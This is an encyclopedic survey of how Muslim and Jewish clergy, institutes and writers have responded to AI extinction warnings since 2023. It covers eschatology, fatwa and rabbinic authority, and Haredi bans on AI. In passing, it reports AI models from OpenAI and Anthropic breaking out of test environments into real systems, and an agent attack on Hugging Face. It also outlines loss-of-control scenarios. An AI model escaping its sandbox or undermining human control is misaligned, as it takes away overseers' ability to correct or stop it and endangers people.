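# Muslim and Jewish religious commentary on AI extinction warnings since 2023

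## The extinction warnings and what each tradition teaches about the end

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and company heads have publicly warned that the technology could kill all or nearly all humans. Imams, rabbis, Islamic research institutes and lay religious writers have responded in sermons, legal opinions, scholarly papers and newspaper columns. Islam and Judaism each have a developed eschatology, a teaching about the end of history and what follows it, in which God brings about the end. The warnings describe an end that engineers would cause by mistake, and commentators disagree about whether, and on what terms, a believer can accept that as possible.

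### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

The earliest warning, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter dated 22 March 2023, with 31,810 signatures by the institute's count. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The same series of questions covered propaganda and the automation of jobs. The letter does not contain the word "extinction", and a preacher who had read only this letter could reasonably take it as a warning about lies, unemployment or the end of the species.

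The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, so religious writers who wanted to answer it had to supply the scenario themselves.

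A warning that gave a probability and a time span reached a mass audience in September 2026, almost a year after the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building such systems. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, he posted on Tuesday 8 September and reached more than 100 million people overnight. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) dates the post to Monday, and Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI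 Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) dates it to 9 September.

Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time current employees agreed with Coxon, the man who left. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

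Hubinger's figure is one man's judgement and nobody can check it, but it is not eccentric. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the attention this resignation received to events in the months before it, when an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had made outsiders take notice. That is a commentator's guess two days after the event, but a plausible one. Within a week the heads of the leading companies were also talking about a slowdown; Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* lists Dario Amodei, Sam Altman,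 Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. The argument continued into November, when more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

A religious text can only respond to warnings published before it was written. A sermon from April 2023 can respond to the pause letter but not to later warnings. A paper from 2024 may be responding to the one-sentence statement, but it can't be responding to Coxon. Little can be inferred when a text from before September 2026 doesn't mention a 10% risk within a decade.

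### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence, the word in Coxon's post, means an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher threshold. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) quotes him as describing an intelligence vastly greater than that of contemporary humanity combined. In Bostrom's account, a system that reaches human level improves its own design, each new version does so faster than the last, and the system soon far surpasses people. In his standard example, a machine without malice, whose only goal is to make paperclips, uses up the Earth's resources, including human beings, because its designers built in no safeguard.

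Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is the step between such a machine and the deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a case as loss of control when regaining command would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the chance. Some of the experts surveyed in the report consider extinction a plausible result. Others answer that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the report's expert panel judged that current systems showed only early signs of what loss of control would require. That summer, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and got into real computer systems. These incidents made the panel's judgement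 somewhat less reassuring, although both companies could still pause their evaluations and add safeguards.

A person can fear loss of control without expecting extinction. The panel also names the marginalisation of humanity as a possible outcome, and a sermon about people becoming servants of their own machines may refer only to that.

Thelot thinks the likeness between these scenarios and religious prophecy counts against them. On this view, both follow a script in which a flawed world hears a prophecy, suffers a tribulation, nears destruction, and reaches utopia through some rescue. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The inference is weak, since a story's resemblance to prophecy doesn't affect whether engineers can control a machine. The extinction warning also departs from the script because nobody is rescued and nothing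 comes after, which a believer would notice first. In Islamic and Jewish teaching, the end leads to judgement or peace.

### The Hour and its signs

The Qur'an calls the end of the world the Hour, and only God knows when it will come. *Signs of the End of Times*, a khutbah (Friday sermon) for 3 October 2025, is an example of how officials preach about it. The sermon comes from the Mufti Department of the Malaysian state of Pahang, the office of the state's senior scholar of religious law, and names no author.

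The preacher starts with the doctrine that belief in the Day of Judgement is one of the six pillars of faith. He then turns to the signs of the Hour, the events that the Qur'an and hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did) place before the end. The minor signs amount to a slow decay of society. Scholars die and ignorant people replace them as leaders, drinking and adultery spread, and killing becomes so common that killers do not know why they killed. A single hadith lists the ten major signs: smoke, the Dajjal, a beast, the sun rising in the west, the descent of Jesus, Gog and Magog, three great sinkings of land (in the East, in the West and in Arabia), and a fire from Aden that drives people to the place where God will gather them.

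The entry on the Dajjal in CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, recounts the Islamic story of the end from the hadith collections. The Mahdi, a "rightly guided" ruler, comes first and brings justice for some years. Then the Dajjal, the great deceiver, appears. He is a one-eyed man who works miracles, claims to be the Messiah and wins over all but a few. He is about to defeat the Muslims when Jesus comes down from heaven near Damascus, pursues him and kills him. Gog and Magog, destructive peoples whom an ancient king had shut behind a barrier, break out and besiege Jesus and his companions until God destroys them overnight. The last signs follow, then the resurrection and the judgement.

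Muslims differ on this sequence. The Qur'an never names the Dajjal. Twelver Shi'a, the largest Shi'a group, believe that the hidden twelfth Imam, not Jesus, kills him. Okan, Yerzhan and colleagues (2026), in *Mahdi, 'Isa and al-Dajjal in Islamic Eschatology*, find that mainstream Sunni theology affirms both the return of Jesus and the reality of the Dajjal, because many separate lines of transmission support the reports, while the Mahdi is more disputed. A minority expects no bodily return of Jesus and holds that a Muslim may doubt it without leaving the faith. The Egyptian mufti Muhammad Abduh (1849–1905) and his student Rashid Rida read the Dajjal as a symbol of deceit and evil, and later writers have identified him with colonialism, consumer society and, most recently, AI. Much of this modern writing is openly antisemitic, as CDAMM documents at length.

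Taken literally, the sequence requires people to be alive almost until the end, because the Dajjal must have people to deceive and the fire must have people to drive. A believer who reads it this way therefore has a reason to doubt that a machine could kill everyone first. But nothing in the ten signs rules out the death of most of humanity beforehand, and according to the hadith about senseless killing, Muslims should expect slaughter. A symbolic reading weakens the reason further, since a symbol of deceit doesn't require people to be alive at some future date.

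The Pahang preacher also tells his listeners not to believe any prediction of the date of the Hour. He cites the medieval commentator Ibn Kathir, who wrote that God has not disclosed it even to angels or messengers. Hubinger gave odds on a human accident within a decade, so a preacher can treat them as a forbidden prediction only if he has already decided that the accident and the Hour would be the same event. The Pahang sermon, given two and a half years after the pause letter, does not mention AI. Its practical lesson is the traditional one, that a sensible person examines himself and works for the life after death.

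### The messianic age, the birth pangs and the promise to Noah

Jewish sources have no agreed list comparable to the ten signs. Jewish teaching about the end centres on the messianic age, an era of peace and knowledge of God under the Messiah. Thelot quotes the two classic passages about it, both from Isaiah. In one, the nations beat their swords into ploughshares and stop learning war. In the other, the wolf lives with the lamb, and knowledge of God fills the earth as water covers the sea. This age arrives within history and on this earth, but Jewish thinkers have long disagreed about how far it breaks with nature. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and codifier of Jewish law, read the wolf and the lamb as a metaphor for Israel living safely among former enemies, and taught that the world would keep its ordinary course.

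Rabbinic texts place a period of troubles, called the birth pangs of the Messiah, before the peace of the messianic age. The Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic law code, describes a time of insolence and high prices in which the wisdom of scholars decays and truth is missing, much like the minor signs of the Hour. Some rabbis in the Talmud dreaded this period so much that they hoped the Messiah would come, but not in their own lifetimes. The troubles also include the war of Gog and Magog. In Ezekiel's prophecy, Gog is an invader whom God defeats. The Talmud also contains a curse on people who calculate the date of the end. The pangs can be terrible, but the metaphor of birth does not support an ending in which nobody is left.

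God's promise to Noah bears on extinction more directly than anything in the messianic texts. After the flood in Genesis, God makes a covenant with Noah, his descendants and every living creature that a flood will never again destroy all life, with the rainbow as its sign. On a narrow reading the promise covers only floods of water, but some rabbis read it more widely. In a Talmudic story, the kings of the nations ask the prophet Balaam whether God might send a flood of fire instead, and Balaam replies that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh. Even on this wider reading, the oath binds God, and Genesis leaves open whether he must also stop human beings from destroying themselves.

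### Four answers to the question of possibility

Is it theologically possible, then, for AI to end humanity? Four positions are open to a Muslim or Jewish writer.

- Yes, as an ordinary human disaster. God has left people free, and they can destroy themselves with AI as they might with nuclear weapons. Prophecy offers no guarantee against it.
- Only as the end that God has timed. Humanity will not die out before the moment God has fixed, and if AI has a part in it, the part is that of a sign or an instrument.
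- Disaster yes, extinction no. AI may kill on an enormous scale, but some people will survive, because God promised as much to Noah or because events that require living people have yet to happen.
- No answer, because the writer never raises the question.

These positions lead people to act differently. Someone who expects an ordinary human disaster has the same grounds for demanding regulation as a secular campaigner. Someone who sees only God's appointed end is more likely to preach repentance, as the Pahang preacher does, though repentance can include giving up a dangerous project. Belief in a surviving remnant is hardly a reason to relax, since a promise that humanity will continue does not protect any particular person or city.

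Some texts are hard to classify. A writer who says only that the Hour is in God's hands has neither affirmed nor denied that people could wipe themselves out before it. "AI could destroy us" may be a considered view in a scholar's paper and a figure of speech in a sermon on pride. Silence is the easiest to misread, because a writer may have disbelieved the warning, had no interest in it, or never heard it.

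### Who speaks, and for whom

Neither religion has a single head who could settle the matter. In Sunni Islam a mufti is a scholar qualified to issue a fatwa, a legal opinion that in most places binds only the person who asked for it, and often not even them. In Malaysia, however, a fatwa that a state publishes in its official gazette has legal force for Muslims in that state. The sultan of Pahang appoints the state's mufti, and Malaysian religious authorities supply mosques with sermon texts, so the October sermon is official teaching, unlike one imam's opinion, though it is not a fatwa. Councils of scholars issue collective opinions, which carry more weight than a single scholar's because several had to agree. A mosque imam leads prayers and preaches to his own congregation, and may have long legal training or very little. Islamic research institutes publish papers under their authors' names,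 and these have no binding authority. Twelver Shi'a come closest to a hierarchy, since ordinary believers follow the rulings of a senior living jurist.

A rabbi's ordination certifies learning in halakha, Jewish religious law, but the rabbi's rulings carry authority only among those who accept them. Orthodox Jews take hard questions to a few widely respected legal authorities. The Conservative movement's law committee votes on written opinions but leaves the decision to each congregation's rabbi, and Reform opinions are advisory. A denomination's rabbinical body therefore speaks only for its own members. Among Haredim, the strictly Orthodox who limit their contact with modern culture, the heads of Talmudic academies and the rebbes of Hasidic groups also guide their followers on matters well beyond halakha, including which telephones and computers to use.

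A commentator's religious rank matters less on questions about the end of the world than on legal ones. A fatwa council can rule on whether a Muslim may use an AI system for some purpose, but it cannot make a weak hadith more reliable. Okan and colleagues describe how Muslim theologians graded claims about the end times by how widely a report had been transmitted and whether a figurative reading was necessary or merely attractive. They argue that modern political uses of the end-time figures often skip these tests. In Judaism, teaching about the Messiah mostly belongs to the non-legal part of the Talmud, where rabbis disagree freely and nobody issues a ruling. Maimonides warned that no one would know the details until they happened. A lay columnist who quotes Isaiah or a hadith on the Dajjal holds no religious office, so readers have to judge the column by its sources and reasoning.

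## How often religious commentary on AI mentions extinction

Most Jewish and Muslim commentary on AI is not about extinction. A Jewish essayist complained of this in *Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down (Part 1)*, arguing that rabbis write most about the questions that matter least. The essayist, who goes by his first name, Shmuel, hosts *The Rishonim*, a podcast about medieval rabbinic scholars. He claims no authority to rule on anything and warns readers not to expect answers.

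His essay seems to date from early April 2025, since he wrote it around two years after ChatGPT's release and broke off to get ready for Passover. An earlier post, *AI the Rabbi?*, fits that date. In it he mentions that he has only recently started his newsletter and that the daily Talmud cycle is in the first 20 pages of tractate Sanhedrin, which it reached around the turn of 2025. So he wrote the essay almost two years after the one-sentence extinction statement and well over a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

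### Four questions, ranked

Shmuel sorts the subject into four questions and puts them in order of increasing importance:

1. Can AI perform religious commandments or help people perform them? In practice this mostly means studying Torah, Jewish scripture and the teaching built on it.
2. Are AI systems alive, do they have souls, and what is special about humans?
3. Will AI take away a large number of jobs?
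4. Is there a significant chance that AI will go rogue and try to destroy humanity, or bring on some other mass catastrophe?

He places a practical question above all four: whether a Jew should be using or building AI tools at all. Applied to catastrophe, the question becomes whether a conscientious Jew must avoid adding even a minuscule amount of uncertain risk.

He says that the more important the question, the less attention rabbis give it. By his account, there are countless articles and lectures on AI and Torah study and a moderate number on AI and souls, while jobs come up in passing and catastrophe gets virtually no serious treatment. These are his impressions, and his only figure, that about a quarter of the Torah teaching he sees online mentions ChatGPT, is a guess. His fourth question, on catastrophe, also covers much more than extinction, including people using AI to hurt others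 and a range of harms to society. If rabbis neglect even this broad category, they must be writing very little about extinction.

Shmuel gives two reasons for the neglect, both of which he finds understandable. The first is that rabbis see no emergency. A rabbi who is asked by phone whether a chicken soup is kosher doesn't first check whether the kitchen is on fire, and most rabbis have seen chatbots as no more of an emergency than television or TikTok. The second is that rabbis have few texts to work from. Shmuel knows of no Talmudic passage on a society brought down by its own technology. He has more to draw on when he discusses learning Torah from a machine, because Jewish scholars argued for centuries about learning it from angels. Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century author of the standard code of Jewish law, kept a diary of what an angelic voice taught him, while the Gaon of Vilna refused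 to listen to such messengers.

Few traditional texts bear on the question, but there are more than Shmuel suggests. The Talmudic story of Balaam and the flood of fire deals directly with whether all flesh could perish, though it doesn't involve machines. He does think that a more creative reading of the tradition would reach the hard questions, and that a lack of precedents wouldn't excuse failing to think about them.

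Shmuel names three exceptions whom he credits with thinking seriously about the technology: David Zvi Kalman, who wrote a doctorate on how halakha responded to new ways of keeping time; Moshe Koppel, an AI researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel; and Jonathan Ziring, a rabbi who has lectured often on AI. Thinking seriously about AI does not have to include thinking about extinction. Kalman's *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024), a reply to an essay by Koppel, does not mention it. Kalman worried that rabbis would rule on what individuals may do and ignore the systems themselves. For instance, they might decide whether a family may feed a dead parent's writings into a language model so that the grandchildren can "speak" to their grandparent, without asking whether companies should sell such a product.

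Kalman's essay also suggests a third reason for the silence, which may be the best of the three. Rabbis mostly answer the people who come to them. Governments, large corporations and a few very powerful individuals make the most consequential decisions about AI, and Kalman observes that they don't usually ask rabbis for guidance.

### Chabad.org's index, entry by entry

Shmuel gave no counts, but a small one can be made from *Judaism and Artificial Intelligence*, an index page on Chabad.org, the website of the Chabad-Lubavitch Hasidic movement. The page lists twelve essays and videos by the site's own scholars. One is about NEO, a household robot that went on sale in late 2025, so the editors have probably added to the page since Shmuel wrote. The table sorts the entries under Shmuel's four questions, based on their titles and blurbs. As in Shmuel's work, Sabbath law goes under the first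 question and manners towards machines under the second.

| Entry | What the title and blurb raise | Shmuel's question |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Tay & the Tree | What an AI takeover would look like | 4 |
| The Kabbalah of Text-To-Image AI | New technology in art | None |
| Is AI the New Tower of Babel? | Using technology without a purpose | None |
| Chanukah and the Battle of Artificial Intelligence | The victory of the human being | 2 |
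| From Golems to AI | Whether a humanoid can be Jewish | 2 |
| "The Trolley Problem" in Judaism | Sacrificing one life to save many | None |
| Has ChatGPT's New Image Generator Gone Too Far? | Fake pictures | None |
| Should I Say Thank You to NEO the Home Bot? | Gratitude towards machines | 2 |
| Can You Stop AI From Stealing Your Voice? | Use of a person's likeness without permission | None |
| Are Alexa and Siri OK for Shabbat? | Voice-activated devices on the Sabbath | 1 |
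| The Fundamental Jewish Principles Guiding the Ethical Use of AI | Dignity, justice and responsibility | None |
| Can AI Replace Rabbis? | Machines as religious teachers | 1 |

One of the twelve entries mentions an AI takeover. Its example is Tay, presumably the chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users taught it to post racist abuse. The Babel entry has a line about becoming technology's slave, but this is not a loss of control, because the slave is someone who uses a device without a purpose and could put it down.

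The count supports Shmuel's claim that his fourth question, extinction, rarely comes up, but not the claim that the more important a question is, the less attention it gets. Souls and human uniqueness get three entries, religious practice gets two, and jobs, which he ranked second in importance, get none. Half of the entries fit none of his questions, mostly because they deal with forgery or general ethics. Twelve titles are too few to prove much, and an article may discuss extinction even if its blurb doesn't mention it.

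Other Jewish outlets cover similar topics. The AI page of 18Forty, a Jewish educational site, includes essays on consciousness and the soul, an article on deepfakes and a list of five uses for AI in Jewish life. 18Forty also hosted a panel on whether AI can responsibly answer questions of halakha (Jewish law). Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) quotes one of the people behind Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, who expected the great challenge to be "how to be human".

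### Muslim institutes, preachers and scholars

The most thorough Muslim text on AI ethics in this period is *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), from the Yaqeen Institute, an American centre for Islamic research. In it, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues set out a method for judging AI by fiqh, Islamic jurisprudence. A jurist should first check the aims of the law, the facts about the technology and the likely consequences, then weigh the benefits of a use against its harms. Their worked example is the AI-generated fatwa, and they conclude that AI may help scholars with research and pass on settled teaching, but may not issue rulings.

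The five authors then list problems that need more work from Muslim scholars: truth and religious authority, liability, authorship, the environment, and Muslim countries' dependence on Western computing infrastructure. They do not mention human extinction anywhere in the paper. They come closest at the end of a technical appendix, in a passage on what sceptics fear, where they mention autonomous weapons and questions about human oversight and "the boundaries of control" alongside inequality, misinformation and surveillance.

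Two of the authors hold doctorates in electrical engineering and computer science, and a third is a doctoral student who works on language models, so ignorance of the field can't be the reason. They also mention the first global AI safety summit and criticise Anthropic for its retreat from safety commitments in February 2026. A likelier reason is that they see AI as a tool without will or moral agency. They reject any comparison with a trained dog or a small child that causes damage, because they believe designers can constrain an AI system's behaviour. On their account, harm generally comes from companies that release immature systems for profit, not from an inherent inability to control them. Loss of control is then a kind of negligence. A month later, AI systems from OpenAI were breaking out of their test environments, which made it harder to maintain that designers can constrain them.

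The method could easily be applied to extinction. Life is one of the five things that Islamic law exists to protect, and AbuTaleb and colleagues want life-threatening uses of AI addressed before matters of convenience. They hold that preventing harm comes before securing benefits, and that the law may prohibit something that could lead to grave harm before the harm is certain. They don't say how probable the harm must be, which a jurist would have to decide before ruling on a 10% chance of extinction.

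The institute's earlier statement, *How Yaqeen Institute Approaches AI* (AbuTaleb, Aboussad and Alkiek, 2025), published on 1 December 2025, explains only how its staff use AI and what limits they observe. It treats AI as permissible under certain conditions and discusses six groups of risks: privacy, false or un-Islamic content, authorship, copyright, the devaluation of human scholarship, and environmental cost. It mentions killing with AI only where people have used AI to target other people, in Gaza and elsewhere. An organisation's policy on its own software can't be expected to cover human extinction, so the omission means less here than in the June paper.

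Four days after that statement, on 5 December, the official sermon text for preachers in the United Arab Emirates was *The Blessing of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued by the federal authority for Islamic affairs. It describes AI as the fruit of minds that God gave to humanity, and as a help in cultivating the earth, which God entrusted to people as his successors. The sermon urges listeners to learn about AI, teach it to their children, check its output and not let it make them lazy. It mentions harm only in general terms, advising listeners to know AI's harms and avoid them, and praying that technology should not become "a door to harm or tribulation". The second half thanks the country's rulers for their foresight and mentions the country's high rank in international AI indices.

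The Emirati sermon is official preaching, so it reaches more people than anything an institute publishes. But it is also government policy in a country that has invested heavily in AI, and it can't show what an Emirati imam privately thinks about extinction. It praises AI and says nothing of the Hour, whereas the Malaysian preacher in Pahang two months earlier went through the signs of the Hour without mentioning AI.

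*Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (Abdelnour, 2025) surveys what troubles Muslims about AI but does not discuss whether AI might kill people on a large scale. Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour, a theologian with posts at Al-Azhar University in Cairo and at a centre for Muslim-Christian studies in Oxford, takes up four worries: that AI might lead prayers, that people might accept it as an interpreter of the Qur'an, that reverence for it might become idolatry, and that it might develop a theology of its own. He replies that using an intelligent tool is not idolatry unless people revere the tool or give it the trust they owe to God alone. He answers the other three worries by pointing to what a machine lacks, such as intention, faith and accountability.

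Some of the scholars Abdelnour reviews discuss superintelligence, but they connect it with problems other than extinction. Yusuf Çelik expects AI to surpass humans in intelligence and power, and concludes that what makes humans distinctive must be their capacity to answer God's love. Yaqub Chaudhary fears that people will come to rely on algorithms in place of God. According to Abdelnour, Shoaib Malik treats AI's risks as intellectual provocations rather than "existential dangers". The contrast with Chaudhary suggests that this phrase refers to dangers to faith.

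Abdelnour cautions against alarmism and says Muslims should not reject AI's development outright as a threat. He never discusses the extinction warnings, so he can't be dismissing them. He does mention the atomic bomb, contrasting J. Robert Oppenheimer with al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician whose algebra served Islamic inheritance law, to show how far technical power has outrun moral purpose. The remedy he proposes begins with the individual user's heart and intentions. He grants that regulation is also necessary, but reforming users does little about a danger that arises inside a few laboratories.

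At least one Islamic ethics paper of the period mentions extinction. In *Exploring Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Research for Islamic Ethical Guidelines* (2023), Nawi, Khamis and colleagues, five scholars from Malaysia and Brunei, sort AI into narrow, general and superintelligent systems. They note the fear that superintelligent AI will destroy humans, which they attribute to science fiction and the *Terminator* films. They also warn, in passing, that AI without proper guidance would threaten humanity. Researchers and company heads had been publicly issuing the same warning since the spring of that year, but readers who see it presented as a film plot have little reason to ask a jurist about it.

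### What official bodies have said

None of these Muslim authors speaks for the most influential Islamic authorities. Those include Al-Azhar, the Cairo mosque and university to which many Sunnis look for guidance; Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa office; the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from many Muslim countries; and the senior jurists whom Twelver Shi'a follow. Abdelnour writes as an individual scholar. Umer Khan, who co-wrote Yaqeen's June paper, sits on the executive of the Fiqh Council of North America, but Yaqeen attaches a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. These texts don't show whether any of the larger authorities has addressed extinction.

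The same caution applies to the Orthodox, Conservative and Reform rabbinical organisations. Gil Student, a rabbi who works in publishing at the Orthodox Union, wrote about AI on the website of the Rabbinical Alliance of America, an Orthodox body (Student, 2026), but an article there is not a resolution by the organisation's members. He thinks rabbis are right to worry about AI, because the mind is the defining human asset and people must not hand their thinking to a machine. He accepts that banning technology works for some communities, but in his own he wants to teach children to use AI as an aid to thought. According to *Israel's Budding Alliance with Moldova* (2025), from Tikvah's daily digest of Jewish writing, he had earlier asked who is liable when a chatbot or robot does damage. That is a classic halakhic question, and it concerns damage that leaves people alive to seek compensation.

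### The Haredi campaign against AI

The fiercest religious opposition to AI comes from Haredi leaders, whose published reasons concern holiness and study. Gold, in *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*, reported that most Hasidic communities around New York were already banning AI outright and thought it far worse than the unfiltered internet. The article apparently dates from the last days of May 2023, just after the festival of Shavuot and almost exactly when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. One Hasidic leader, the Bobover Rebbe, called AI "the entranceway to the abyss", but he was talking about sin rather than extinction.

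On 4 January 2026 Elya Ber Wachtfogel, who heads a yeshiva (a Talmudic academy) in South Fallsburg, New York, gathered the leaders of more than a dozen yeshivas and four Hasidic dynasties in Lakewood, New Jersey. Keene spoke to three attendees for *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* Their main concern was social. They argued that someone used to a chatbot that tells him what he wants to hear will lose the ability to cope with friction at home. They also objected to AI in Torah study. The medieval commentator Rashi taught that a life of Torah consists in toiling over it, and in their view a person who gets his Sabbath-table talk from AI skips the toil that makes it holy. One leader told Keene that two Jews who study together connect the divine sparks in their souls, and that a machine makes the exchange sterile.

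Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* adds addiction, deceptive "relationships" with chatbots and the exposure of children to sin. The matter was urgent because anyone can now call or text an AI service from an ordinary phone, including the "kosher" phones that Haredim use to avoid the internet. The rabbis agreed on a day of prayer and fasting. People who could manage a full fast alongside their duties were to do so, and everyone else was to fast for half the day. Schools and yeshivas were to spend part of that day explaining the dangers and promoting phones that block AI.

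A second meeting followed on the Thursday. According to The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva*, Malkiel Kotler, one of the heads of Lakewood's largest yeshiva, said that Torah learned through AI would not merit the blessing that Jews say before study. The fast still had no date. Some Haredim mocked it, and one joked that it was the first "AI-generated fast".

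Keene thought this might be the first religious case against AI by any group of Jewish denominational leaders. Gold's report shows that individual Hasidic courts had acted in 2023, but in Lakewood Hasidic, non-Hasidic and Sephardic leaders acted together for the first time. Senior rabbis of the Gur Hasidim went further on their own in February. They forbade all contact with AI systems and called AI "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

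On Thursday 28 May the Satmar Rebbe, Aaron Teitelbaum, gave a live emergency address to Satmar institutions around the world. Tikvah's *In Lebanon, Did the U.S. Blink First, or Iran?* (2026) identifies him as the leader of one of the two branches of the largest Hasidic group. According to Israel National News, he called AI an "impurity" that anyone can reach in a moment, even on a kosher phone. He said that families had been able to keep computers and smartphones out of the house, but that there was no such solution for AI, and that young people and even married students were "descending directly into hell". He required his followers to report anyone with a connection to AI to the administration of that person's institution, and said that whoever kept silent would bear the sin.

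AI researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction or something close to it, but several of these writers use "existential" in other senses, so a search for the word would greatly overcount mentions of extinction. Lakewood Alerts refers to an "existential spiritual danger". AbuTaleb and colleagues use "existential threat" for something that could destroy a community's faith, and remark that a late fatwa seldom poses such a threat. Abdelnour calls the anxiety about AI existential because people fear what its development shows about who they have become. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, says that anti-AI Haredim consider the risks existential, then describes the loss of a way of life.

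The Haredi bans would also do almost nothing about that risk, even if everyone obeyed them, because they restrict users and the danger Coxon described comes from the companies that train the systems. A boycott by a small community is relevant only to Shmuel's question about minuscule contributions. Full obedience is also unlikely. Byron notes that no central body governs the Haredi world, so the Lakewood decisions do not bind all Haredim. In 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear their leaders condemn the internet. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the original aim was a total ban and that filtering became the compromise.

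### How far the samples reach

These texts are a small, non-random sample. All are in English or come from English translations or news reports. Most Muslims hear sermons in other languages, such as Arabic, Urdu, Indonesian and Turkish, and Hasidic rebbes usually address their followers in Yiddish. Israel National News includes only a few sentences from the Satmar broadcast. Thousands of imams and rabbis preach every week without leaving a transcript, and some may well have talked about extinction.

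The kind of text also affects how often extinction comes up. Someone who advises believers on using AI already assumes that they will be alive to use it, so a collection made up largely of such advice will understate how much the clergy worry about extinction.

Every text here with a known date, except Byron's article of October 2026, came out before Coxon resigned. This timing allows a rough test of Shmuel's first explanation, that rabbis ignored catastrophe because no alarm had been raised. If that is right, they should have begun to write about it after the alarm was raised in September. The writer Max Hollander was still making a similar complaint in November, which counts a little against the explanation, though two months is a short time for a rabbinic literature to change.

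## Whether rabbis think AI could end humanity

A small number of rabbis and Jewish scholars have written directly about whether AI could cause human extinction, and hardly any of them rule it out. They disagree about how likely it is and whether it deserves attention ahead of more immediate problems. The doubters mostly cite the limits of the technology, the motives of the companies or the long record of false alarms, and none of them argues that God would prevent extinction. Nearly all of these texts are essays, columns and interviews, which are not binding under Jewish law (halakha).

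### A synagogue's answer to the 2023 statement

Shul in the Wood's *AI on the Altar*, a synagogue essay on the weekly Torah reading, quotes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and says it came out "this week", which dates the essay to within days of 30 May 2023. The writer called the statement alarming, wanted the ethicists already working on AI to step up their discussions, and asked for controls to avoid "the nightmare scenarios".

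That week's reading describes the offerings the tribal princes brought to the altar, and the rest of the essay is about the altar. The Torah forbids building it from hewn stone. Rashi quotes a midrash, a rabbinic interpretation, which explains that this is because the altar lengthens life and iron, the metal of swords, shortens it. Michel Twerski, a Hasidic rabbi in Milwaukee, takes the iron tool to mean technology in general, which "shortens" life by shortening the time tasks take. The writer concludes that spiritual growth has no shortcuts and that no advance in AI can hasten or damage it.

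The call for controls is a practical answer to the statement. The theological part offers consolation but doesn't address the warning of extinction, because only living people can repent or bring an offering. The midrash itself concerns an instrument that kills, so it is closer to what the signatories feared than Twerski's reading of it is.

### Software without desires

Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi with a doctorate in physics, answers readers' questions on his website. One reader asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had forecast that the human species would probably no longer exist in a century or two, partly because AI might develop desires of its own. Abraham dismissed Harari as a babbler. When another reader then asked whether there was any chance that AI would destroy humanity, Abraham replied in *The End of Humanity* on 8 July 2024 that "there's always some chance".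 He wrote that some software that went out of control would be enough, without a gang of robots, and that consciousness and independent desires have nothing to do with it.

This answer is technical, only a few sentences long, and contains no theology. It also gives no number, so "some chance" could mean one in ten or one in a billion. But Abraham separated the danger from the question of whether machines are conscious, while many longer Jewish essays on AI conflate the two. In the next comment, a reader said humans were more likely than AI to destroy humanity. These views don't really conflict, because in the scenario that worries AI researchers, humans build the software and fail to control it.

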